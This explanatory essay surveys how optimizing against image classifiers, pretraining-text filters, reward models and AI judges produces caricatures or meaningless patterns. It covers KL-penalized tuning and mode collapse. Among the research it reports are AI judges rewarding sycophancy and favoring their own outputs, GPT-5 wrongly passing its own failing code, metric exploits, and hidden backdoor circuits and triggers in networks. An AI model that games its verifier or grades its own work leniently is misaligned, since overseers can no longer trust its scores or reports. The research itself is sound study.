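$$\mathrm{IS} = \exp\Big(\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(y\mid x)\,\|\,p(y)\big)\Big).$$

Here $p(y\mid x)$ is the network's distribution over classes for one image, and $p(y)$ is the average of these distributions over all images. With 1,000 classes, the score can range from 1 to 1,000.

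In *A Note on the Inception Score*, Barratt and Sharma (2018) built a generator to exploit the Inception Score. The generator starts from random noise and takes 100 small gradient steps towards the first class, then does the same for each of the other 999 classes. Its images were meaningless but scored 986.10. In the same tests, real ImageNet photographs scored between 63 and 66, and the best published generators scored around 10. When Barratt and Sharma started from the outputs of an ordinary image generator instead of noise, the score was about 900, and the images looked no more natural than before the optimization.

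The score also measures variety only across classes, so a generator that repeats the same 1,000 images, one per class, can get the maximum score.

Barratt and Sharma also analyze a one-dimensional case that resembles the example of the two bird species. The generator with the highest Inception Score alternates between minus infinity and plus infinity, and it outscores a generator that reproduces the real data exactly. These outputs are pure caricatures, whereas the same exploit produces noise in images with thousands of pixels.

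Hardly anyone trains a generator directly on the Inception Score, but many researchers have used it to decide when to stop training or which design to keep. Barratt and Sharma argue that this selection also pushes generators towards adversarial examples, though more slowly. They expect the effect to be significant only if researchers keep selecting by the score for a long time.

### Constraints that make the images recognizable

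To learn what a network has learned, researchers run the same search with added constraints, a practice called feature visualization. *Feature Visualization* (Olah et al., 2017) describes the resulting images as idealized examples of what a network detects.

The constraints are needed because an unrestrained gradient mostly adds fine detail, whereas photographs consist mostly of broad, smooth areas. One common constraint penalizes large differences between neighboring pixels. Another shifts, rotates or rescales the image at random before each step, so that a pattern gains little if it works only in one exact position. The search can also adjust the strengths of waves that add up to the image, rather than individual pixels, which makes smooth patterns easier to find. None of these constraints contains any information about lions, so if a lion's mane appears, it must have come from the classifier.

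Features of the target class appear in the optimized images. Zhu and Cangelosi optimized images for four networks and found red and black spots for the ladybug class, orange and black wings for the monarch butterfly, and clusters of yellow-green shapes for the pineapple. Images optimized for MobileNet, the smallest of the four, tended to contain several ladybugs or butterflies. Images optimized for a vision transformer, which relates distant parts of an image from its first layer on, were more diffuse and lacked clear outlines.

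Images optimized against a classifier typically repeat features. Wang and Torr (2022), in *Traditional Classification Neural Networks are Good Generators*, complain of dog images with copies of dog eyes everywhere. A second pair of eyes is further evidence for "dog", and a smoothness penalty doesn't limit the number of eyes. Nguyen and colleagues infer that networks learn parts and textures more than the overall structure of objects. If networks relied more on overall structure, an image with dozens of fox ears would score lower than one with two.

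Wang and Torr also complain that searches from different random starts yield images with similar content and style. Nguyen and colleagues found the opposite with their loosely constrained search. The results probably differ because Wang and Torr's constraints eliminate most of the unrelated high-scoring images, and the few kinds that remain resemble one another. If so, part of the sameness comes from the constraints.

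Even a good visualization shows only one aspect of a class. Olah and Schubert, in an article subtitled *How neural networks build up their understanding of images*, warn that optimization usually gives "just one extremely positive example", whereas a search through real photographs finds varied ones. Zhu and Cangelosi summarize a 2016 method that produces a separate image for each kind of input that activates a neuron, such as different views of the same type of object.

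Researchers can also reward variety directly. Wang and Torr optimize *N* images of a class together and add the penalty

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{div}} = \sum_{i\neq j} h(x^i)\cdot h(x^j),$$

where $h(x)$ is the list of features that the classifier computes just before its last layer. The penalty grows as the images become more alike in these features. A further penalty applies when the average and the spread of the features differ from those of real photographs of the class. Wang and Torr report that this second penalty improves variety significantly.

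Wang and Torr also pass each image through a masked autoencoder, a network trained to fill in hidden parts of pictures, before the classifier scores it. Noise that the reconstruction removes therefore can't raise the score. The results look much more like photographs than earlier visualizations, and they conclude that ordinary classifiers have learned the distribution of their data. This conclusion seems too strong, because the autoencoder learned from pictures and the penalty on average and spread uses statistics of real photographs. Much of the realism and variety may not come from the classifier's score.

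Wang and Torr's best evidence is a score of 6.88 on FID, a standard measure where lower is better, against 6.95 for a leading generator and about 135 for an earlier visualization method. But FID compares the average and spread of features in generated and real images, which is close to what the added penalty optimizes. They also label their score as coming from a differentiable variant of FID, so the comparison with other generators is uncertain.

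### How the images compare with real photographs

An image can look right to people and still activate a network differently from any photograph. *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) proposed a test for this. The researchers recorded how strongly each unit in each layer of the Inception-V1 network responded to photographs and to optimized images of the same class, then correlated the two sets of responses. On their scale, 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes.

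Through the first two thirds of the network, the optimized images scored about 0. In these layers, the responses to an optimized cat resembled those to a real cat no more than the responses to an airplane did. The similarity increased only in the last third. Geirhos and colleagues also note that optimized images usually activate units much more strongly than any natural image does, as one would expect of a caricature.

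They showed how differently a network can process natural and optimized images by building one that handles the two separately. A small added circuit detects which kind of image the input is with 99.5% accuracy. Adding it lowers the network's accuracy on ImageNet only from 69.1% to 68.7%, but an attempt to visualize one of the network's classes can now produce any image the designer chose, such as the Mona Lisa.

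Geirhos and colleagues also proved that a neural network's highest and lowest possible scores reveal little about its other scores. Given only those two scores and one input that attains each, no method of predicting the network's scores on other inputs can guarantee a smaller error than always guessing halfway between the two. This is a worst-case result, and a particular trained network may be more predictable. Still, finding the highest-scoring image does not by itself show how a classifier ranks ordinary ones.

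Tagade and Rumbelow (2023), in *Prototype Generation*, designed their method to pass the test of Geirhos and colleagues. They first adjust random noise until the network finds all classes about equally likely. Then they raise the logit of the chosen class, with a smoothness penalty and random shifts, rotations and rescalings. For 11 classes, they averaged the network's responses to 100 photographs and calculated the correlation of other images with that average:

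| Image compared with the class average | ResNet-18 | Inception-V1 |
|---|---|---|
| Optimized image | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| Photograph of the same class | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Photograph of another class | 0.41 | 0.40 |

The optimized images were closer to the class average than the typical photograph was. A measure that also accounts for response strength gave the same result in 55 of 67 layers of ResNet-18 and 150 of 223 layers of Inception-V1. For comparison, three images made with an implementation of Olah's method had correlations of 0.22 to 0.33 on ResNet-18. This is the strongest evidence that maximizing a class score can produce something like a prototype.

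However, Tagade and Rumbelow chose the ranges of the random shifts, rotations and rescalings from 125 combinations, using this same correlation on goldfish images with ResNet-18 as the criterion. The search came close to the average because they had picked constraints that brought it there, although goldfish were not among the 11 classes and the good result on Inception-V1 suggests that the choice carries over to other networks. Tagade and Rumbelow also acknowledge that the method does not rule out hidden circuits like the one that produced the Mona Lisa.

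The image optimized for "academic gown" prominently showed a light-skinned face. ResNet-18 recognized gowns in 72.5% of photographs of lighter-skinned wearers and 60% of photographs of darker-skinned ones, and Tagade and Rumbelow found that lighter-skinned people were over-represented in ImageNet. In this case the search reproduced the majority version of a class, including a feature unrelated to gowns.

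Classifiers often rely on such accompanying features. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) trained a simple classifier for each of 148 objects, such as horses, on a network's internal responses. For each object, they then collected images that the classifier had wrongly accepted and trained a second classifier on these as if they showed the object. The second classifiers were trained without any images of the object, yet they averaged 74% accuracy, compared with 81% for the first ones and 50% for guessing. The blue water in Nguyen and colleagues' "starfish" probably has a similar origin.

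Less common features of a class can disappear. Tagade and Rumbelow later entered a competition in which contestants had to identify triggers hidden in a network by the organizers. For example, the network classified about 31% of photographs containing a fork as a cicada. In *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024), Tagade and Rumbelow report that maximizing the logit "tended to obscure subtler features" in favor of stronger ones the network had learned from ordinary photographs. They switched to an objective based on cosine similarity, which compares the directions of vectors and ignores their magnitudes, and added a reward for variety. They correctly guessed three of the four secret triggers, but the stronger features still dominated many images.

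This is a practical observation without measurements, and planted triggers are an artificial kind of feature. But it fits the hypothesis about canonical outputs, because it suggests that a feature can raise a class's score and still be hard to find in an image optimized for that score.

### Robust classifiers

If adversarial examples come from features that people can't see, a classifier that ignores those features might give its highest scores to images that people recognize. Adversarial training aims to produce such a classifier. Developers alter the training images slightly to cause errors, and train the network to classify them correctly anyway. *Searching for the Essence of Adversarial Perturbations* (2022) cites several studies, including a 2019 study by Santurkar and colleagues, as evidence that this training makes the changes a gradient search produces easier for people to understand.

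Images synthesized from robust classifiers may look typical of their class partly because of the starting image, and not only because the classifier prefers typical examples. *Interpretable Computer Vision Models through Adversarial Training* (2023) describes a procedure that starts the search for an image of a class from noise drawn from a normal distribution fitted to real images of that class. The starting image may therefore already have the class's typical colors and rough layout.

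Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested robust classifiers more severely in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*. They describe an earlier experiment in which researchers searched for images that two classifiers labeled differently with high confidence. When one classifier was robust and the other ordinary, people tended to agree with the robust classifier's label. When both were robust, the images were often unrecognizable.

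Reznik and colleagues repeated this kind of search with four of the best robust ImageNet classifiers, using an image generator to constrain the images. An evolutionary search adjusted the generator's input until one classifier was confident that the image showed, say, a lion and another that it showed a race car. This produced 1,008 images. Sixty people then chose between the two classes, with ten judging each image.

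The four classifiers agreed with people's choices in 48.6% to 51.3% of cases, while the majority view of the other participants predicted a person's choice 85% to 87% of the time. An average near 50% was inevitable, because each choice had to match one of the two classifiers and contradict the other. But one of the four could have agreed with people much more often than the others. In simulations where people's judgments followed one classifier's predictions, that classifier agreed with them in 85.5% to 87.9% of cases. None of the four came close, even for images on which all ten people agreed.

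A fairer comparison uses 17 other robust classifiers that played no part in creating the images. On average, these agreed with an individual person 67.3% of the time, while two people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Reznik and colleagues found no sign that the more robust of these classifiers were more human-like. They explain that adversarial training controls a classifier's behavior only on images very close to real photographs, and a search can easily move beyond those.

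### Prototype, caricature or meaningless pattern

The findings cover all three of the outcomes that a search might have:

| Search | What restrained it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Small changes to photographs | Closeness to the original | Meaningless pattern, perhaps with faint class features |
| Inception Score exploit | Number and size of steps | Meaningless pattern |
| Evolved patterned images | A preference for regular patterns | Caricature, often unrecognizable without the label |
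| Feature visualization | Smoothness and random transformations | Caricature with repeated parts |
| Prototype generation | Transformations chosen for closeness to real photographs | Close to a prototype |
| Disagreements between robust classifiers | An image generator | Object-like image, often not of the class the classifier assigned |

Smoothness constraints are enough to turn static into a caricature, because they remove fine noise but don't stop the search from adding extra eyes or buttons. Tagade and Rumbelow needed real photographs to choose constraints that brought their images near the prototype. Wang and Torr likewise used statistics from real photographs to make their images more varied. A classifier's score alone seems to supply the features that distinguish a class, but not the right number of them or the range of forms its members take.

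The images that robust classifiers labeled differently do not fit neatly into any of the three categories. People usually agree about what the images show, so they are not meaningless, but often at least one classifier assigns high confidence to a different label. Many are adversarial examples if the test is whether people see anything that warrants the score, even though they came from a generator trained to produce natural images.

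## What reward models and AI judges prefer in text

Searching for an image that a classifier scores highly can produce static, because little keeps the search close to real pictures. Text verifiers mostly score fluent writing, so the narrower question for them is whether the more familiar of two equally good answers scores higher.

### Quality filters for pretraining text

The simplest case is the filter that many developers use to choose pretraining text. They start with a large crawl of web pages and a small collection they trust, such as Wikipedia articles or well-explained answers to questions. They train a classifier to tell the two apart, score every web page with it, and keep the pages with the highest scores. The filter therefore selects pages because they look more like the trusted collection than the rest of the web does.

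Like the bird classifier, an ideal filter compares how common a kind of page is in the trusted collection with how common it is on the web. As Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025) point out in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, this isn't quite the same as measuring how much a page looks like the trusted collection.

Suppose that encyclopedia entries make up 10% of the trusted collection and 5% of the web, while worked physics problems make up 1% of the trusted collection and 0.05% of the web. An encyclopedia entry scores 10/(10 + 5), or 0.67, and a physics problem scores 1/(1 + 0.05), or 0.95. The filter selects the physics problems first, even though encyclopedia entries are ten times as common in the trusted collection.

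Nait Saada and colleagues trained small language models on the pages that such filters kept, varying the trusted collection and the strictness of the filter. Stricter filtering usually raised the models' scores on ARC-Easy, a science quiz. But with every trusted collection except ARC-Easy itself, the models first got better at predicting the trusted text as filtering became stricter, then got worse. With two of the collections, models trained on strictly filtered pages predicted the trusted text worse than a model trained on the unfiltered crawl.

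This decline doesn't rule out a preference for prototypes, because a filter that kept only pages from the very center of the trusted collection would also leave a model badly prepared for the rest of it. Sorting one trusted collection into ten parts by classifier score gives better evidence. Stricter filtering kept improving the models' predictions on the top-scoring part but sharply worsened them on the bottom-scoring part, which consists of the trusted documents most like ordinary web pages. The filter was selecting pages for how much they differed from the ordinary web, which made them closer to caricatures of the trusted collection than to prototypes of it. It still helped on the quiz because the top-scoring documents were also the most similar to the quiz questions.

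Nait Saada and colleagues doubt that such a score measures quality. They propose that a model trained on truly cleaner data should do better, even on messy text, than a model trained on the messy text, because clean data is easier to learn from. This held for deliberate mixtures of clean and messy documents, but not for the filter's selections. They conclude that the score is closer to a measure of similarity in style or subject.

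In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) tested how style affects the filter behind FineWeb-Edu, a widely used collection of pretraining text. The filter is a small classifier that imitates a language model's ratings, from 0 to 5, of how educational a page is. They had another language model rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia while keeping the information. The filter's average score rose from 1.19 to 1.49, and the scores of two similar filters rose by about 0.4. With a cutoff of 3, each filter rejected the original but admitted the rewrite for roughly 5% to 7% of the pages. The FineWeb-Edu filter's average score rose in all 26 subject areas, although some areas, such as science, started much higher than others.

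Some of the increase may be deserved, since rewriting can make a messy page clearer. But the ratings used to train the filter also look too high. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz asked people to rate 100 of the pages whose scores had changed most, using the same criteria, and their ratings averaged 0.77 points below the language model's.

### Lists, length, jargon and vagueness

The answers that raters compare usually differ in many ways at once, so a reward model that seems to prefer long answers may be scoring them higher for the extra information they contain. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* by Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) uses counterfactual pairs to separate these effects. For each question, a language model rewrites an answer to add one feature, such as list formatting, and then rewrites the result to remove it. Bharadwaj and colleagues compare the two rewrites with each other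 rather than with the original, so that both versions carry the same traces of rewriting.

The study tested length, list structure, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user), with 100 questions for each. Four reward models and three AI judges scored pairs of responses, and three people voted on each pair. The verifiers chose the structured version in 89.5% of cases and the longer version in 60.1%. Across all five features, their choices differed from the human majority's 39.4% of the time.

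The preference for lists is the largest of these but also the easiest to defend, because people liked the lists about as much as the reward models did. The reward models disagreed with the majority of people on only about 15% of the list pairs, but on more than half of the pairs for jargon and vagueness, which is worse than chance. The AI judges were worst on length and vagueness. They also chose the sycophantic version in roughly 75% to 85% of cases, compared with about 50% for people.

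Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for the source of these preferences in 2,500 comparisons from the data used to train all four reward models. When only one of two answers used list formatting, raters chose that answer 65.5% of the time, and when only one used jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time. The reward models seem to have learned stronger versions of these preferences. On the counterfactual pairs, the presence of a feature had an average correlation of +0.36 with a reward model's choice and −0.12 with people's choices.

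Jargon is the clearest example. Raters barely favored it in the training data, where it may have accompanied real expertise, and they liked it less when it was the only difference between two answers. The reward models still rewarded it, as one would expect of classifiers that give weight to whatever separates preferred answers from rejected ones. This does not show a preference for typical text, since "adipocyte lipolysis" is less familiar than "weight loss".

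Retraining on counterfactual examples helped unevenly. Bharadwaj and colleagues took pairs in which neither answer had a given feature, added the feature to the rejected answer, and trained the reward model to rank the altered answer below the preferred one. Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average gap between how often models and people chose the altered version fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. Disagreement fell by 22.8 points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length, but rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for structure and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. The method trains the model to penalize a feature whether or not people object to it, and these reward models had not overvalued structure or sycophancy before retraining. Their general accuracy stayed about the same.

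Other developers have also overcorrected. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) gave five reward models school mathematics problems with a wrong answer and a correct one, then replaced the correct answer with a wordier correct one. An older reward model picked the correct answer more often when it was wordier. Several newer models, trained on data meant to remove the preference for length, picked it less often. Tuning a chatbot against these newer models may therefore make its answers uniformly short instead of uniformly long.

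### Goblins in ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces a verbal habit of ChatGPT to a reward. It reports that use of the word "goblin" rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, and "gremlin" by 52%. The words appeared mostly in metaphors and became more common with later models.

ChatGPT then offered a "Nerdy" personality, whose instructions called for playful language. It accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins, nearly 80 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT. OpenAI compared training outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same tasks that contained neither word. The reward for the Nerdy personality tended to be higher for the outputs with either word in 76.2% of the datasets it checked.

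The company does not describe how it computed this reward, but a learned verifier presumably scored playfulness. Goblins are not typical of English prose, and probably not of playful prose either, but they help distinguish a playful answer from a plain one, much as red stitching helped an image classifier recognize a baseball. The reward therefore made outputs more alike without favoring typical text.

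The habit also spread beyond the setting in which OpenAI rewarded it. As creature words became more common in answers with the Nerdy instructions, they increased by nearly the same proportion in answers without those instructions. OpenAI later found many examples with goblins and gremlins in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. According to OpenAI, developers reuse some of a model's outputs as training data, so a habit can return in the next model. OpenAI retired the personality, removed the reward and filtered the data, but GPT-5.5 had already started training.

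### Preferences inherited from the base model

A reward model starts out as a language model, and it may keep some of what that model learned about which words are likely. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) looked for such effects by using ten open reward models to score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" This search of 128,000 to 256,000 tokens per model is exhaustive, unlike the gradient searches on images.

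The reward models tested overvalued frequent tokens. This is fairly direct evidence of a preference for the familiar, though only for one-word answers. Frequency doesn't fully determine the scores, since the smallest model scored "LOVE" highest but also ranked rarer words near the top, with "felicity" second and "sonder" not far behind.

The highest-scoring answer depended on the base model. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, a follow-up by Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), describes two reward models that one developer trained on the same preference data. The one built on Google's Gemma gave its highest scores to variants of "Love", and the one built on Meta's Llama to variants of "Freedom". More generally, reward models built on Llama ranked words about individual achievement higher, while those built on Gemma ranked words about relationships higher. The same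 difference appears in the probabilities that the underlying language models assign to these words, even before tuning. When the researchers trained their own reward models from both bases with identical data and settings, the difference persisted.

Whole answers show a similar but weaker effect. *RewardBench 2*, a 2025 test suite for reward models, compares the rankings of reward models built on different base models. Reward models tend to rank answers from their own base model slightly higher than reward models built on other bases do. Differences in answer quality can't explain this, because all the reward models rank the same answers.

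Fein and colleagues measured the effect of model style more finely. They computed how probable an answer is under one language model, per byte of text, and subtracted the median for a panel of other models:

$$\Delta s_m(x,y)=s_m(y\mid x)-\operatorname{median}_{p\neq m}\,s_p(y\mid x).$$

A high value for Qwen, for example, means that the answer reads more like Qwen's writing than like that of the other models. Fein and colleagues correlated these values with the scores that five reward models gave to 4,800 answers. The correlations averaged only about 0.1 in absolute value, but for each reward model, the correlations for some language models were as strong as 0.2 to 0.4, positive or negative. Correlations of that size correspond to 4% to 16% of the variation in how the reward model ranks answers.

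Some of these correlations were negative, so a reward model can also give a family's phrasing lower scores. The measure is designed to exclude text that every model assigns high probability, so it can't detect a general preference for familiar writing. It also doesn't control for quality, and answers in one family's style may be better on average.

Fein and colleagues also tried a simple correction for several biases. They average the reward model's internal representations of answers with a feature, subtract the average for answers without it, and scale the result to a direction *p* of length one. They then remove that direction from the representation *h* of every new answer:

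$$h' = h-(p\cdot h)\,p.$$

The correction reduced the biases for length and for an answer's position in a list. It also reduced the penalty for hedging, which had lowered accuracy by an average of 22.6% when a correct answer began with an expression of doubt. It failed for sycophancy because reducing the reward models' agreement with mistaken users had side effects, such as reducing their agreement with users who were right. Fein and colleagues argue that model style will also resist the correction because it is tied to an answer's content and has several sources. They demonstrated the failure only for sycophancy, so for style this remains a well-motivated prediction.

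### AI judges and predictable text

AI judges often favor their own writing, even when nobody tells them who wrote it. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) found that this self-preference grows with a model's ability to recognize its own text. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed that a judge may favor its own text without recognizing it, because it favors any text that is predictable to it and its own is the most predictable.

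The usual measure of this is perplexity. For an answer *y* of *T* tokens to a prompt *x*, it is

$$\mathrm{PPL}(y\mid x)=\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln p(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\Big).$$

An answer's perplexity is 2 if a model gives every token a probability of one half, and 4 if it gives every token a probability of one quarter. Lower perplexity means more predictable text.

Wataoka and colleagues measured GPT-4's bias toward its own answers using Chatbot Arena, a set of 33,000 conversations in which people chose between two models' answers. GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred GPT-4's answer, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other one. That gap somewhat overstates the bias, because people preferred GPT-4's answer in 88% of these pairs, and a judge that chose the usual winner when unsure would also show a gap.

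The perplexity test covered six open models, because GPT-4's probabilities were not available. Most of the six favored the answer with lower perplexity, and four did so more strongly than people did. When differences in perplexity were equal, most judges favored their own answers about as often as other models' answers. This suggests that judges favor text because it is predictable rather than because they wrote it. Llama models tested later were also more sensitive to perplexity than people were. *Play Favorites* (2025) summarizes a similar earlier finding by Stureborg and colleagues as a tendency to give higher scores to text with lower perplexity.

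*Who Judges Matters* by Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) extends the test from single models to families. It uses larger and smaller models from four families (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi), and no judge grades its own answers. Qwen judges supported Qwen's answers more than other answers, by 16 percentage points, while Yi judges showed no such preference for Yi's. Much of this difference reflects quality rather than bias, because Qwen's answers were the strongest in the set and Yi's the weakest.

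Awuni and colleagues compared how different judges rated the same answers. The Qwen judge gave Qwen's answers 62.0% support, while the other three judges gave them 54.4%. Every judge favored answers from its own model family, by 3.4 to 8.4 points. The effect held when they added human verdicts on quality to the analysis.

Text from the judge's own family was also about twice as probable per token, with a typical perplexity of 2 compared with 4 for other families. When Awuni and colleagues took this into account, the family effect shrank by 61% but remained statistically significant. They do not treat the reduction as proof that predictability causes the preference. General similarity of style, measured with embeddings, did not predict the judges' choices.

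The order of the answers affects the judges more than these preferences do. When Awuni and colleagues swapped the order of two answers, the judges changed their pick in 55.4% of cases. Averaging over both orders removes most of this effect, but it also turns many real preferences into ties.

### Whether the favored text is simply better

A strong model that prefers its own answers may be right to do so. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* using mathematics, factual questions and code, where an exact checker can determine which answer is correct. When Qwen2.5-72B chose its own answer to a mathematics problem over another model's, and only one of the two was correct, its own was correct 96.6% of the time.

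The same model still preferred its own answer 86% of the time on problems it had got wrong. Strong models erred less often than weak ones, but when they did err, they were more likely to prefer their own answer, especially in mathematics and factual questions. Having the judge reason at length before its verdict reduced this bias.

*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* by Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) identifies a flaw in tests of whether judges prefer their own answers. A judge that can't solve a problem will probably also struggle to grade it, and may pick a wrong answer by guessing, whoever wrote it. Roytburg and colleagues therefore replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. They count as self-preference only the extra support a judge gives its own errors compared with the other model's.

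This control removed an average of 89.6% of the self-preference in reproductions of four earlier studies, and about half of the results lost statistical significance. On a reading test, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 gave its own wrong answers an average 33.5% probability of being the better choice, compared with about 41% for other models' wrong answers. Some bias remained, particularly in larger models. On open-ended questions, where a panel of other AI judges decided which answers were worse, the control eliminated self-preference in the smallest Qwen2.5 model, but the 32-billion-parameter version still favored its own worse answers by 11.9 points.

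Researchers usually use panels of this kind when no exact checker exists. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) defines bias as the difference between a judge's score for its own answer and the panel's judgment of that answer. But the reference judges may share the bias, for instance if they all favor predictable text.

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) avoid this problem in part of *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*. They had judges decide whether code would pass individual unit tests, then ran the tests. GPT-5 wrongly passed its own failing code about 20 times as often as it passed failing code from unrelated models. The ratio was about 1.7 for Claude models and about 1 for the largest Gemma model. GPT-5 rarely made such mistakes, as its verdicts were 97% accurate overall. A preference for familiar phrasing may explain the bias, but a model that misunderstood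 a task when writing the code may also misunderstand it when grading.

These controls test whether authorship matters and are less suited to testing whether judges prefer familiar text. A judge that favors predictable writing from any author would also favor other models' predictable wrong answers, and Roytburg and colleagues' comparison would subtract that preference along with the guesswork. The perplexity studies are more relevant, but they compare natural answers that differ in content as well as predictability. Comparing judges with human raters helps only partly, because the raters may also prefer familiar text.

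### Closeness to the verifier's own examples

No published study seems to have measured how close the highest-scoring outputs of a reward model or AI judge lie to the examples it learned from, which would directly test whether verifiers favor their prototypes. One could have a reward model score a large batch of new answers and check how their distance from the preferred answers in its training data changes as the score rises. The distance should keep shrinking up to the highest scores if the model favors prototypes, but shrink and then grow if it favors caricatures. The new answers would have to be equally good, which is easiest to ensure on tasks with an exact checker, because reward models fit poorly where people disagree about quality.

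Nait Saada and colleagues come close to running such a test on quality filters, and their result suggests caricature. For reward models, the nearest evidence is in *RewardBench 2*. Reward models trained on preference data from Tulu, an open family of language models, favored Tulu models' answers more than those trained on a different collection did. They may prefer text that resembles their training examples, since the Tulu data includes answers written by a Tulu model. But developers had also used the same data to tune a later Tulu model, whose answers may score well because they satisfy the recorded preferences.

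AI judges are harder to test this way because they usually have no graded training examples to compare with. Perplexity is the closest substitute, but it measures how well a text fits everything the judge has learned to predict, including bad answers.

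## How optimization turns a small preference into sameness

Many preferences verifiers learn are slight. In the comparisons that Bharadwaj and colleagues examined, for example, raters chose the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time. If a reward model learned exactly that preference, it would score the answer with jargon about 0.18 points higher. Whether that difference matters depends on how tuning converts scores into probabilities.

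### The optimum under a KL penalty

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that a model tuned only to raise its average score, with no KL penalty, does best by always giving the single highest-scoring answer, however small that answer's lead. This would be true even with a perfect verifier and a search that tried every possible answer. Researchers have seen reward maximization make text less varied and less fluent in translation, summarization, story generation and dialogue.

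With the penalty, the best tuned model has a simple formula. For one prompt, the objective is

$$J(\pi)=\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y)-\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}.$$

Since $r(y)$ equals $\beta\ln e^{r(y)/\beta}$, the two sums combine into one:

$$J(\pi)=-\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}.$$

This looks like a KL divergence, except that the denominators don't add up to one. Dividing them by their total *Z* gives a proper distribution,

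$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta},$$

and the objective becomes $\beta\ln Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. The first term is the same for every tuned model. The KL term is never negative, and is zero only when π equals π\*, so π\* is the unique optimum.

Tuning multiplies each answer's original probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales. Korbak and colleagues interpret this as Bayes' rule, with the reference model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. They credit the penalty with preserving the reference model's fluency and variety.

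How much variety the tuned model keeps depends on β. Suppose two answers are equally probable before tuning and differ only in jargon, which gives one a 0.18-point lead. With β = 1, the optimal model gives the leading answer 54.4% of the time, as often as raters preferred it. With β = 0.1, that answer becomes about six times as likely as the other, and with β = 0.01, about 46 million times as likely. Any β below 1 therefore makes the tuned model favor the leading answer more often than the raters did.

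### Reward gaps and equal rewards

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning Is Designed to Mode Collapse*, use the same formula to argue that loss of variety is often what the objective asks for, and not a failure to optimize it. The scale factor *Z* cancels when one compares two answers:

$$\ln\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)}=\ln\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2)}+\frac{r(y_1)-r(y_2)}{\beta}.$$

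They describe β = 0.001 as a common setting. With that value, if two answers start out equally likely and their rewards differ by 0.1, the higher-reward answer becomes about 10⁴³ times as likely as the other.

The penalty is very small at this setting. If a model always gives an answer that the reference model gives once in a million attempts, its divergence from the reference model is ln 1,000,000, or about 13.8. Multiplying that by a β of 0.001 gives a penalty of about 0.014 points of reward. The 10⁴³ figure describes the optimum, and real training usually stops well before reaching it.

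The optimum can also favor unusual answers. In one of GX-Chen and colleagues' examples, a fairly common answer scores 0.75 and another, about seven times rarer, scores 1. The formula predicts that the common answer is more probable when β is above 0.13 and the rare one when β is below it. In their simulation, the more probable answer switched between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10, as predicted. Lowering β therefore gives the verifier's ranking more weight, and the result is conventional only if the verifier or the reference model favors conventional answers.

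When two answers earn the same reward, the second term is zero and the ratio of their probabilities stays as it was in the reference model, whatever the penalty weight β. If one correct proof was 15 times as common as another before tuning, it is still 15 times as common at the optimum.

Some researchers, hoping to cover more alternatives, have tried reversing the KL penalty so that it averages over the reference model's answers instead of the tuned model's. GX-Chen and colleagues show that this gives a different family of optima but doesn't guarantee variety. Here too, tuning never raises the probability of a rare answer relative to that of a common one with the same reward.

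### A reward that evens out good answers

GX-Chen and colleagues propose Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), which changes the rewards so that the optimum spreads evenly over all good answers. One first sets a threshold τ for what counts as good. Among the answers that reach it, one picks the answer *z* that the reference model finds most probable. Every good answer *y* then receives the reward

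$$\bar r(y)=r(z)+\beta\ln\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(z)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)},$$

while answers below the threshold keep their original rewards. In the formula for the optimum, the bonus for a rare answer exactly cancels its low starting probability.

The changes to the rewards can be tiny. Suppose four jokes each earn a reward of 1 and have probabilities of 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10 under the reference model. With β = 0.1, their new rewards are 1, 1.03, 1.07 and 1.14, and the optimal policy produces each joke a quarter of the time.

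In the simplest test, a small language model had to output either 1 or 2 in the right format, and an exact checker rewarded both equally. With ordinary rewards, all but one run ended with the model giving only one number, usually 1, which it had favored from the start. With MARA, many runs gave the two numbers almost equally often while still learning the format.

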